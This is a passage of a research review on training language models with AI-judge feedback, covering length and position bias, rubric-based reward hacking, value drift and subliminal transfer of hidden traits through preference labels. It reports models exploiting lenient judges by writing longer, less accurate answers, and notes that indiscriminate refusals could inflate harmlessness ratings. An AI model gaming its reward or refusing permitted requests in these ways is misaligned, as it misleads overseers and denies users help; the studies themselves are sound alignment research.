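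A second model supplied the gold score in each of these experiments, so none of them measured human approval. They show that a judge's score can diverge from the score of a stronger or independent model. People would probably notice much of the same decline, though exactly how much is unknown.

### What can block the path

Training can only amplify what the model already does at least occasionally. If the model never writes long answers, a judge that favors them has none to reward. Shapira and colleagues show that, for two kinds of answer, the change in one kind's share is proportional to s₀ × (1 − s₀), where s₀ is its starting share. This product is 0.25 when both kinds are equally common and about 0.01 when one makes up 1% of answers. Wang and colleagues think two of their eight runs showed no exploitation because the rewarded feature was so rare that the model hardly ever produced it.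 With longer training, the model might still have learned to exploit it.

A strong KL penalty limits both the bias and real improvement. At t = 4, the judge in the worked example would raise the share of long answers from 50% to only 52.5%. If the same judge picks a better answer over a worse one 80% of the time, the share of better answers would rise to only 59%, compared with 80% at t = 1.

Early stopping involves a similar trade-off. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that the gold score depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and that a KL penalty only had the effect of stopping training earlier, though this result may depend on the training settings. To know when to stop, a developer needs a measure of quality other than the training judge's score. In the medical run, the best point to stop was 360 steps before the end. Claude's scores showed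 this and GPT-4o-mini's did not, but Claude cost 20 times as much per token.

Penalizing the biased feature directly can cause other problems. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted reward for each extra word or part of a word, their model wrote shorter answers, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer trivia questions correctly. Neither of these side effects occurred without the penalty.

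Verifiable rewards do the most to keep a judge's bias out of the model. If a program gives the same reward to every correct answer, long or short, the gap for length is zero and training won't enlarge it. Shapira and colleagues treat any bias in such a reward as a mistake in how the developer specified the check, such as a test suite that accepts a program that doesn't work. But most tasks that developers use judges for have no such check. When the reward combines a check with a judge's score, as in *DEEPRUBRIC*, the judge's biases can still enter the model through that score.

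## What happened when models were trained on AI labels instead of human ones?

The cleanest way to test how AI labels affect a model is to train two copies of it on the same prompts and answer pairs, with an AI judge labeling the pairs for one copy and people labeling them for the other. Other people then compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a 2023 study by Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google, comes close to this design, and its evaluators liked the two models about equally.

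### Why the evaluators should be people

If the judge that supplied the labels also evaluates the trained model, the result mostly shows how well the model has learned that judge's preferences. Suppose a judge picks the answer with headings in 80% of pairs that people consider equally good. Training on its labels makes a model that never used headings add them to every answer, with no other change. People would pick the trained model's answers over the original model's half the time, but the judge would pick them 80% of the time.

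Testing a model is less circular when the judge is different from the one that labeled its training data. Yang, Guo and colleagues used a different judge, but they don't treat its grades as the truth. It may reward the same faults as the first judge.

Human evaluators often prefer longer answers, so a study should report the length of each model's answers. The evaluators may also share the tastes of the people who supplied the labels, which would favour the model trained on human labels.

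Experiments that compare human and AI labels also have to keep the form of the feedback the same. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings of two answers contradicted a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons, both for people and for AI. The choice between ratings and rankings also strongly affected how the trained models performed. An experiment that compared human rankings with a judge's scores would therefore change both the source and the form of the feedback.

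### Lee and colleagues' comparison

Lee and colleagues trained PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful and harmless conversations. The human labels came from existing datasets by OpenAI and Anthropic, and the AI labels came from PaLM 2 L, a much larger model. Three human evaluators ranked the answers for each item, without ties.

The table gives the results for summaries and helpful dialogue. The last column estimates how often each model would win if both answers were the same length.

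| Comparison | Task | Win rate | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against starting model | Summaries | 71% | 59% |
| Human labels against starting model | Summaries | 73% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | Summaries | 50% | 47% |
| AI labels against starting model | Helpful dialogue | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against starting model | Helpful dialogue | 64% | 61% |
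| AI labels against human labels | Helpful dialogue | 52% | 50% |

The starting model's summaries averaged 132 characters. Training on AI labels raised the average by 32 characters to 164, and training on human labels raised it by 29 to 161. Without the human-label result, a researcher might have attributed the whole 32-character increase to the AI judge.

For summaries, the length correction removes more than half of each trained model's margin above 50%. Some of the removed margin may have been deserved, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. The researchers also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset but left it out of their main results. After they corrected for length, neither human nor AI labels gave a meaningful improvement on it.

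Evaluators rated 88% of answers from the model trained on AI labels as harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model. But they rated only harm, so a model could raise its score by refusing more requests.

Two details make the comparison harder to interpret. For summaries, the reward model for AI labels started from the fine-tuned summariser, while the one for human labels started from plain PaLM 2 XS. Each was slightly more accurate with its own starting point. The researchers also used a language model judge, along with their own reading of a dozen examples, to help choose the final version of each trained model. This could have favoured versions that suited a language model judge, even for the model trained on human labels, and hidden a difference between the two.

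### A much worse judge trained an almost equally good model

Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with PaLM 2 XS as the judge. It agreed with human labels on only 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 L, and had a position bias that nearly always favoured the second answer. Yet evaluators preferred the model trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the larger judge. The difference was not statistically significant, and at equal length both models beat the starting model 59% of the time.

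The small judge's position bias probably did little harm because the researchers averaged its verdicts over both orders of each pair, so a choice based only on position became a label close to 50%. The pairs where the content did affect the judge's choice were apparently enough to improve the model.

A reward model's accuracy on human labels was also a poor guide to how well the final model performed. Reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human preferences less accurately than those trained on human labels, by 5.1 percentage points for summaries and 8.2 for helpful dialogue, but the models trained with them did equally well. Lee and colleagues also compared two prompts for the judge. The prompt whose labels agreed better with people's led to a less accurate reward model but a better summariser. This comparison covered only two models, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

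### AlpacaFarm's matching rankings

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm* to test whether researchers can develop training methods on cheap simulated labels and reach the same conclusions as with human ones. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations and had it answer another 10,000 instructions. They collected two sets of labels for pairs of its answers, one from crowd workers and one from OpenAI models acting as judges. In the main comparison, people evaluated the models trained on human labels, and AI judges evaluated the models trained on AI labels. Both compared each model's answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

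The two rankings of training methods had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 among only the models the researchers had trained themselves. The best training method, a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, raised LLaMA's win rate from 44% to 55%.

Matching rankings don't show that the two kinds of labels produce similar models. If AI labels made every trained model 50% wordier, the order of the methods could stay the same. The main comparison also doesn't measure how people would rate the models trained on AI labels.

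AlpacaFarm shows that AI labels can match human agreement rates without being equivalent to human labels for training. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with people 65% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (66%). But its labels were more uniform than human ones and could lead to different conclusions about training methods, especially about over-optimisation. To imitate people more closely, Dubois, Li and colleagues used 13 simulated annotators and reversed 25% of the training labels at random.

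Those reversals also make AlpacaFarm a weaker test of judge bias. They would reduce a 60% preference for longer answers to 55%, and a developer using AI labels would have no reason to add them.

### Better labels or better examples?

A model trained on AI feedback may improve because the judge is more capable than whoever wrote the demonstrations. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) pointed out that many open models were trained first on answers from GPT-3.5 and then on preferences from GPT-4, a stronger model. They asked what would happen if the models were trained on GPT-4's answers from the start.

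The experiments used several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. Usually, a model was first trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers on 10% of the prompts, then trained by DPO on GPT-4's or Claude's preferences for the rest. This could raise its win rate by more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone, though Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. But models trained only to imitate the judge's own answers did as well or better in every case. After a model had been trained to imitate GPT-4, adding GPT-4's preferences did not significantly improve it.

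No people labelled or evaluated these answers. The judge that supplied the preferences also scored the finished models, using the same prompt. Sharma and colleagues used the same judge for both because they wanted to know which method would score highest with that judge.

This comparison doesn't show which method people would prefer. A judge may favour a model trained on the judge's own answers, a problem known as preference leakage, and this could have helped the models that imitated GPT-4. The models trained on GPT-4's preferences also had an advantage, because they had learned to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly. We can't tell how much each advantage contributed without human evaluators or an unrelated judge.

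The Google results support only part of Sharma and colleagues' explanation. The demonstrations for the summary task, written by Reddit users, were also weak, since evaluators preferred each trained model's summaries to them about 80% of the time. But the model trained with the PaLM 2 XS judge improved even though the judge was no larger than the model. A judge can therefore be useful without being stronger than the model it trains, at least when the demonstrations leave room for improvement.

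Sharma and colleagues caution against applying their conclusion to human feedback. People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, whereas a language model needs about as much compute to write an answer as to compare two.

### Mixing human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on human and AI labels together. The resulting summariser beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the summariser trained with human labels alone, and evaluators liked the two equally. So adding AI labels didn't help or do any detectable harm.

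*Constitutional AI* had also mixed human and AI labels but, as Lee and colleagues point out, didn't compare them directly, so it can't show how the AI labels affected the trained model.

Mixing human and AI labels reduces a judge's bias but doesn't remove it. An equal mix of the human and AI verdicts on *PRIMEAPE* would favour the longer answer in about 62.6% of comparisons, still above the human rate of 60.2%. Removing the rest would require an estimate of how the judge's verdicts differ from people's. Liu and colleagues describe theoretical work from 2026 showing that, under certain conditions, human preferences can be recovered by combining many biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones.

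### Models that judge themselves

In self-rewarding training, a model scores its own answers, learns from the better ones through DPO, and repeats the process. *Self-Judge* (2024) traces this approach to a 2024 paper by Yuan and colleagues.

A small bias could grow over repeated rounds of training. Suppose that in every round the model picks the longer answer 60% of the time, and training multiplies the odds of a long answer by 1.5. Starting from 50%, the share of long answers would rise to 60% after one round, 69% after two and 77% after three. A KL penalty wouldn't prevent this if it measured distance from the previous round's model instead of the original one.

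Lee and colleagues trained a model for helpful dialogue, using an exact copy of the starting model as the judge. The judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, and these ratings served directly as the reward. After one round of this training, human evaluators preferred the trained model to the starting one 66% of the time, so the improvement wasn't limited to the judge's own ratings.

Evaluators preferred this direct method's summaries 60% of the time over those produced using a reward model trained on the same small judge's labels. At equal length, they preferred them 56% of the time. Using the judge directly therefore seems to have improved the summaries, but part of its advantage was associated with length. One round isn't enough to tell whether a bias would build up over several.

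### Longer answers under rubric rewards

Answers can lengthen much more when the reward comes from a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) evaluated the results.

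In the medical run with the more accurate judge, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it compared the answers without the rubric. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

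The rubric may have caused much of this growth. About 90% of its weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Even a judge that applied every criterion perfectly would have rewarded an answer more for covering more points. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the criteria for inclusion also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while the criteria for avoiding faults were almost unrelated to length. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these correlations don't prove causation.

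Length also counted in the verdicts without the rubric, because the prompt asked the panel to score conciseness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The contrast was much smaller on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics. The trained model's answers were 1.7 times as long as before training, and the panel preferred the untrained model on 57% of prompts with a clear winner.

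### Small differences between judges, large differences after training

GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, did much more damage in training than its agreement with medical experts would suggest. On answers the experts had marked against rubric criteria, it achieved a macro-F1 of 76.3 against their labels, compared with 80.2 for GPT-OSS-120B. But over the four main training runs, it gave about seven times as many credits that the whole panel rejected as GPT-OSS-120B did.

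Early in the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited, and by the end it rejected 65%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. The model trained on GPT-4o-mini's grades peaked at 0.293 on HealthBench and then fell to 0.277, while the model trained on GPT-OSS-120B's grades finished at 0.316.

This looks like the opposite of Lee and colleagues' result, in which training with a far less accurate judge produced an almost equally good model. The kind of error each judge made probably explains much of the difference. PaLM 2 XS often chose an answer because of its position, but averaging over both orders removed most of the effect, and a model can't learn to make its answer appear second. GPT-4o-mini tended to give credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or merely touched on its topic, and a model can learn to write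 answers like that.

### The same rubric with different judges

In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five different judges on the same medical questions and rubrics, which separates the judge's influence from the rubric's. The table gives the answer lengths they report on 1,000 HealthBench prompts for the models trained with four of those judges.

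| Training judge | Average length, characters | Answers of at least 4,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4,742 | 97.0% |

Training with each of the four judges led to much longer answers, which could be due to the rubric or to a preference the judges share. The gap of more than 1,700 characters between the shortest and longest results is harder to attribute to the rubric, because every run used the same one, but some of it could be chance variation between training runs. The paper's text gives GPT-4o-mini's average as 2,930 characters, which is lower than the figure in the table.

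GPT-OSS-120B was the more accurate judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment but led to the longest answers here, so a developer who chooses a judge for its accuracy can't assume that it will keep answers short.

Much of the extra length may have been unnecessary. When the researchers added a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, answers averaged 1,815 characters and the HealthBench score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. But this evaluation cut answers off at about 1,000 tokens, which put long ones at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini also graded the evaluation, so the scores are partly circular.

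### A judge that preferred shorter answers

If models learn a judge's length preference, a judge that favours short answers should make them write less. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026) provides a small example. The aim was to make a Chinese model with 0.6 billion parameters sound less like an AI. The judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, got all 16 pairs right in a qualifying test with known answers.

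The judge then compared 382 pairs of the small model's short essays, each in both orders. It gave consistent verdicts on 307 pairs and chose the shorter essay in 68% of them. Qian used these verdicts as labels for DPO, without a reward model.

The prompt asked for essays of about 300 characters. The median essay was 237 characters long before training, 151 after training on 89 pairs, and 75 after a separate run on 240 pairs. The second run also trained for more steps, so the number of pairs may not explain the whole difference between the runs.

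The median length still fell when the essays in each pair differed by at most 30 characters. The paper's table puts the new median at 121 characters, while its text puts it at 170. Qian attributes the drop to colloquial style, which tends to be brief, so a model that learns the style also learns to write less. The judge also chose the slightly shorter essay in 62% of these pairs.

The model trained on 89 pairs won 18 of 24 comparisons with the original, lost two and tied four, a win rate of 83% if a tie counts as half a win. This is weak evidence that the essays improved, because the comparisons came from only eight prompts and the same judge model supplied the labels and evaluated the essays. The fall in length is more convincing because counting characters doesn't depend on the judge.

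Even so, the experiment doesn't show that the preference for shorter essays was specific to the judge. The original model often repeated itself, so people might also have preferred essays that stopped sooner. To find out, Qian would have needed to collect human labels for the same pairs and train a second model on them.

### Which transfers have been shown?

An experiment can show that a judge's own bias reaches a model only if it measures that bias in the judge, in the model trained on that judge's verdicts, and in a model trained on human labels. The table shows which of these measurements each experiment made. It includes the earlier experiment in which Wang, Hao and colleagues added artificial biases to a judge.

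| Experiment and feature | Measured in the judge | Measured in the trained model | Measured in a model trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, length | No | Yes, 132 to 164 characters | Yes, 132 to 161 characters |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, length | No | Yes, 2,086 to 5,778 characters | No |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, undeserved credit | Yes | Yes, increased during training | No |
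| Liu, Harrington and colleagues, length | No | Yes, differed by judge | No |
| Qian, shorter essays | Yes, 68% of consistent verdicts | Yes, 237 to 75 characters | No |
| Wang, Hao and colleagues, added biases | Yes, by design | Yes, in six of eight runs | No |

In the experiments by Qian and by Wang, Hao and colleagues, the judge had a preference and the model trained on its labels showed the matching behaviour. Wang, Hao and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the preference caused the behaviour, because they added the biases themselves and could compare the results with training without them. The biased features included a fixed format, so a model can learn a format from a judge that rewards it. It is an inference that current judges' existing preference for markdown would carry over to the same extent.

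Of these experiments, only *RLAIF vs. RLHF* compares the effect of AI labels on length with that of human labels, and training on the judge's labels made summaries about three characters longer. That result comes from a 2023 judge and a task that calls for short answers, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect for newer judges and open-ended questions. In several recent tests, judges favoured longer answers more than people did, and models learn from judges' labels. It is therefore reasonable to expect that some models trained on those labels are wordier than human labels would have made them, but none of these experiments measured that difference for a current judge.

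There is even less evidence about self-preference. Judges often favour text from related models, and a trained model could learn to write such text, but the experiments here didn't test whether AI labels make a model write more like its judge than human labels do. On the available evidence, position bias is the only bias that seems to have little effect on the trained model, provided that the developer averages the judge's verdicts over both orders of the answers.

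## Does AI feedback change a model's values or only its manner?

Here, a model's values are its positions on questions that facts alone can't settle, such as whether abortion should be legal or how much immigration to allow. Its manner is the length, format and tone of its answers. Training on a judge's verdicts can make a model's answers longer, but it is harder to tell whether the training also changes the model's values.

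If a model's values have shifted, it gives different answers to the same moral, political or safety questions after training. To show that its answers have moved away from people's, a researcher also needs human answers to those questions. To show that the AI judge caused the shift, the researcher needs a second model trained in the same way on human labels.

### How a change of tone can look like a change of values

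Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, built a before-and-after test from 550 questions on 11 topics, based on prompts that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots. The model answers each question five times. GPT-4o then estimates the probability that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral, and the averages represent the model's values. If the probability of support rises from 0.40 to 0.60 during training, the drift is 0.20. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92%.

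A model can drift on this measure just by hedging less. Suppose it writes 100 answers about immigration, of which 30 support it, 10 oppose it and 60 weigh both sides. Training makes the model more direct, and 40 of the 60 balanced answers now take a side, splitting three to one like the others. The totals become 60 in support, 20 opposed and 20 balanced. The share in support has risen by 0.30, but comparing only the answers that take a side would show the same three-to-one lean as before.

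*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Training a model against such a reward model would favour direct answers, whatever position they took. Answer length can also distort Bhatia and colleagues' measure. They stopped each answer at 256 tokens, so a long answer that left its conclusion until the end could count as neutral.

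A model's answers also depend on how the questions are worded. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models by adding an emotion, such as pride or fear, to descriptions of the same moral situation. The models rated the situation as more acceptable when the emotion was positive and less acceptable when it was negative, and the added emotion reversed up to 20% of their yes-or-no judgments. If training made a model more responsive to emotional language, its answers to a questionnaire could change even if its general moral position had not. Asking each question in several wordings would help detect this.

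Using a language model judge to measure values adds the judge's own errors to the results. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three judges and three people rated 100 answers on a scale from far left to far right. The judges' average ratings correlated with the people's at only 0.626, though the researchers had deliberately used the type of prompt on which the judges agreed least.

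Judges can also be stricter than people. In *The Culture Within* (2026), 59.0% of answers were consistent with a documented cultural norm according to human labels, compared with 48.6% and 49.5% according to two model judges. Uniform strictness cancels out of a before-and-after comparison, but if a judge is stricter about some tones than others, and training changes the model's tone, the comparison will show a shift in values that didn't happen.

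*EigenBench* (2025) has models judge each other's behaviour against a written constitution. It gives more weight to the verdicts of models whose behaviour fits the constitution better, on the assumption that a kinder model, for example, is a better judge of kindness. The method can rank models by a chosen set of values, but the weighting can't reveal a misreading of the constitution that all the models share.

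### Which stage of training moves a model's positions?

Bhatia and colleagues first trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then trained them on preference labels.

The first stage of training moved the models' positions quickly. When Llama 3 3B imitated WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of staying neutral on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it within the first 9% of training. When it imitated Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, its support for immigration rose by 0.15 instead. These shifts matched the training examples, as 72.3% of the relevant ones in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Language models had written the answers in both datasets, so AI influenced these models' values through the text they copied rather than through AI judges' verdicts.

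For the second stage, the researchers used UltraFeedback, which has AI labels, and HH-RLHF, which has human labels. They conclude that training on either dataset caused little or no drift. The table shows their results for UltraFeedback with three training methods. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point.

| Topic | PPO, support | PPO, oppose | DPO, support | DPO, oppose | SimPO, support | SimPO, oppose |
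|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.07 | +0.06 | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.10 | +0.18 | −0.01 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.10 | +0.27 | −0.03 |

Some of these shifts are too large to call minimal. SimPO raised support on immigration by 0.18, more than the 0.15 from imitating Alpaca, although the two runs had different starting points. The models also became less neutral in all nine cases, so part of the drift may be the models hedging less.

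These shifts are hard to attribute to the values of the judge that labelled UltraFeedback. On immigration and climate change, PPO and SimPO moved the model towards support, while DPO moved it mainly towards opposition, even though all three used the same dataset. The comparison with HH-RLHF doesn't isolate the judge's effect either, because the two datasets contain different prompts and answers.

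Bhatia and colleagues think the drift was limited because the two answers in a pair usually took similar positions and differed mainly in style, which gave a judge little chance to reward one position over another. To test this, they had Qwen2.5-72B write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the labels always favoured the supporting answer, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15, while PPO didn't change it. PPO moved the model further when they weakened the KL penalty.

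When the labels favoured the opposing answers, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, which it had rarely expressed before. As with long answers, it is hard to train a model to adopt a position it rarely takes. With a KL penalty of weight 1, for example, a judge that picks the opposing answer 60% of the time would raise the share of opposing answers from 5% to only 7%.

Preference training can also exaggerate an imbalance of opinion. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They mixed the two groups' answers in 11 proportions, trained three base models on each mixture, and measured

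agreement score = answers matching group 1 ÷ answers matching either group

Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic, and the trained model matches Democrats on 90 questions and Republicans on 10. Its score is 0.90, so it has amplified the imbalance by 0.20. All the models amplified the imbalance somewhat on reworded versions of questions in the training data. On new questions they moved in the same direction, but less. Amplification was weaker when training ended with GRPO, and when the models reasoned before answering.

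Once a model had a political preference, more DPO did little to remove it unless the new data clearly favoured the other side. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed the preference, however strong it was. These results support the view that preference training mostly keeps the values a model already has, though strongly one-sided labels can override them. The labels came from survey majorities, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real AI judge would be that one-sided.

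Developers also use supervised training to instil values. According to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, Anthropic confirmed that it had trained Claude models this way to follow a "soul document" describing who Claude should be and why.

### Values that reward models inherit

A reward model starts out as a language model, even when people supply all the preference labels it learns from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that it keeps some of that language model's values. They asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward each model gave to every token in its vocabulary.

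Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The new study found the same pattern across 54 versions of the question, with Llama-based models ranking words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. The difference was moderate, since even the Llama-based models' ten highest-scoring words included more about relationships (3.67 on average) than about achievement (2.33). The averages for the Gemma-based models were 5 and 0.

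To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Roughly 100,000 pairs from another dataset largely removed it, but didn't close the gap between models based on Qwen and those based on Llama or Gemma. The newsletter Interconnects similarly reports that the personalities of Qwen models are harder to change through character training than those of Llama or Gemma models.

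A model trained with human feedback may therefore also pick up values from the base model underlying its reward model. Replacing the human labels with a judge model's would add another source of model values. But Christian and colleagues tested mostly one-word answers and didn't train an assistant with these reward models, so the effect on an assistant's moral or political positions is unknown. They also didn't compare the rankings with people's answers to the same questions, so it's unclear which base model is closer to human values.

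### Harmlessness and refusals

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* reports the clearest difference between AI and human labels on a safety measure. People rated 88% of answers as harmless when the model was trained on AI labels and 76% when it was trained on human labels. The difference may reflect greater care about harm or simply more refusals.

Indiscriminate refusal could produce the entire gap. If the model trained on human labels began refusing a random half of all requests, dangerous or innocent, it would give half as many harmful answers, and its share of harmless answers would rise from 76% to 88%. A useful test would train one model on AI labels and another on human labels for the same pairs, then count each model's refusals of dangerous and innocent requests separately. If the model trained on AI labels refused more of the dangerous requests but no more of the innocent ones, that would suggest AI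 feedback had changed what the model is willing to help with.

### Can preference labels carry a hidden trait?

A model can pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that models picked up a preference for a particular animal by training on number sequences from a model that had that preference. That model wrote the sequences, so it could leave many small traces in each one, whereas a judge only chooses between texts that another model wrote.

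Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, found that choices alone can be enough. They had Qwen2.5 7B write five continuations of each number sequence. A copy of the same model acted as the judge, with an instruction that it loved cats, for example. For each continuation, the researchers calculated

score = log-probability with the cat instruction − log-probability with a neutral instruction

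The highest-scoring continuation became the preferred answer, and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected answer. After DPO on these labels, the first model's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control model's. Reversing the labels made it 7.9 points lower than the control's. The results varied by animal and were weakest for pandas.

This method makes the trait unusually easy to learn, because subtracting the neutral score removes nearly everything else that affects the judge's choice. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, instead used the judge's full score. They trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, with GRPO to write invented words or numbers, and the reward was the log-probability the judge gave to the text. The judge was a copy of the model being trained, given a favourite animal through a prompt or further training.

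Kim and Choi paired each training run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that favored a different animal. They tested 46 combinations of model, judge, kind of text and pair of animals, and found that the trained model picked up the judge's preference in 17. For two of those 17, they repeated the training but rewarded both runs with the average of the two judges' scores, and the effect disappeared. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals by about 6%.

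They then made judges prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers. The preference for harshness had the largest effect, and the Qwen model came to describe its own style as harsher. But across all three traits, the choices implied by the models' answers shifted by at most about one percentage point. By the end of training, 6 of 12 combinations showed a reliable effect, and in 2 of those 6 the model had moved away from the judge's preference.

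Of these studies, this one comes closest to changing only the judge and measuring the trained model's values. But rudeness and harshness are closer to manner than to values, and the models described their own style instead of answering moral or political questions. Unlike an ordinary judge, this one also never rated the quality of an answer.

Kim and Choi detected no reliable transfer when the judge came from the other model family or had 8 billion parameters. Those judges' scores still varied with the trait, but they favoured different texts, which didn't move the smaller model towards the trait. This suggests the risk is greatest when a model learns from a judge built on the same base model, as in self-rewarding training.

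A shared base isn't always necessary, however. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes Aden-Ali and colleagues' method for filtering an existing preference dataset. The method keeps the pairs for which a hidden instruction most increases a model's preference for the chosen answer. These pairs look unrelated to the instruction, but training on them with DPO produces the behaviour the instruction describes, even in different models. The selection may explain why this worked when Kim and Choi's judges from another family had no detectable effect, since an ordinary judge labels whatever pairs it receives.

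The evidence that models can acquire political values from generated text is more direct. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the outputs of Llama models with known political preferences. The smaller models acquired those preferences even though the training data contained no explicit opinion questions. None of the experiments with labels measured political values.

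### Written principles and human standards

Some people may welcome a shift away from human raters' values. A developer can give a judge written principles, as Bai and colleagues did for harmlessness, and the judge can apply them to every pair, while a crowd worker with many pairs to compare may read quickly and rely on a first impression.

There is fairly good evidence that judges apply written standards well. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge and six people decided whether 90 answers broke particular rules. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, about as high as the kappa between the people. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) had GPT-4.1 and two graduate students rate how strongly 100 answers endorsed limits on human rights. GPT-4.1 gave the same rating as one student 80% of the time and the other 62% of the time,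 while the students matched each other 56% of the time. Neither study compared the judge with hurried crowd workers, so neither tested the plausible claim that judges do better than those workers.

A judge can consistently apply a principle that is wrong. The developer chooses the principles, and the judge has to interpret words such as "ethical". Language model judges draw on a narrower range of values than people do when explaining moral verdicts, so two judges could apply the same principle consistently and still leave out considerations that matter to many readers.

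Whether a shift away from human raters is a loss depends on the raters' role. If they only apply the developer's standards, a model judge that follows those standards more closely is an improvement. But Coyne argues that annotators can also have a form of authority, meaning that their choices count because of who they are, as a jury's do, and not because they are likely to be correct. On this view, a model judge that predicted the public's choices perfectly would still lack the authority to make them.

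Most human raters lack that standing too. Coyne argues that annotators could gain it if they were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agreed to be bound by their decisions. A small group of graduate students or crowd workers doesn't meet the first condition. A model that moves away from their values therefore isn't necessarily moving away from the public's, and researchers would need a representative sample to show that it is.

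### An experiment that would isolate the judge's effect on values

None of these studies trained matched models on AI and human labels for the same pairs and then compared their moral or political positions, so the claim that AI feedback moves a model's values away from people's is still a hypothesis.

Researchers could test whether AI feedback changes a model's values or only its manner by starting with one fine-tuned model that sometimes takes each side of a contested question. They would collect pairs of its answers that take opposite positions but match in length, format and degree of hedging. Two judges from different model families would each label the pairs twice, once with written principles and once without, and two separate representative samples of people would label the same pairs. The researchers would then train a copy of the model on each set of labels, using the same method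 and settings.

The second human sample is there because feedback from two groups of people would also produce somewhat different models. If the models trained on the two human samples differed by 4 points in their support for a policy, a 5-point difference between a model trained on AI feedback and one trained on human feedback would be weak evidence of the AI judge's influence.

Each trained model would answer several wordings of new survey questions for which the public's answers are known. People who didn't know which model wrote each answer would classify the position it took. The researchers would report neutral answers separately from the balance of support and opposition. They would also count each model's refusals of dangerous requests and of innocent ones.

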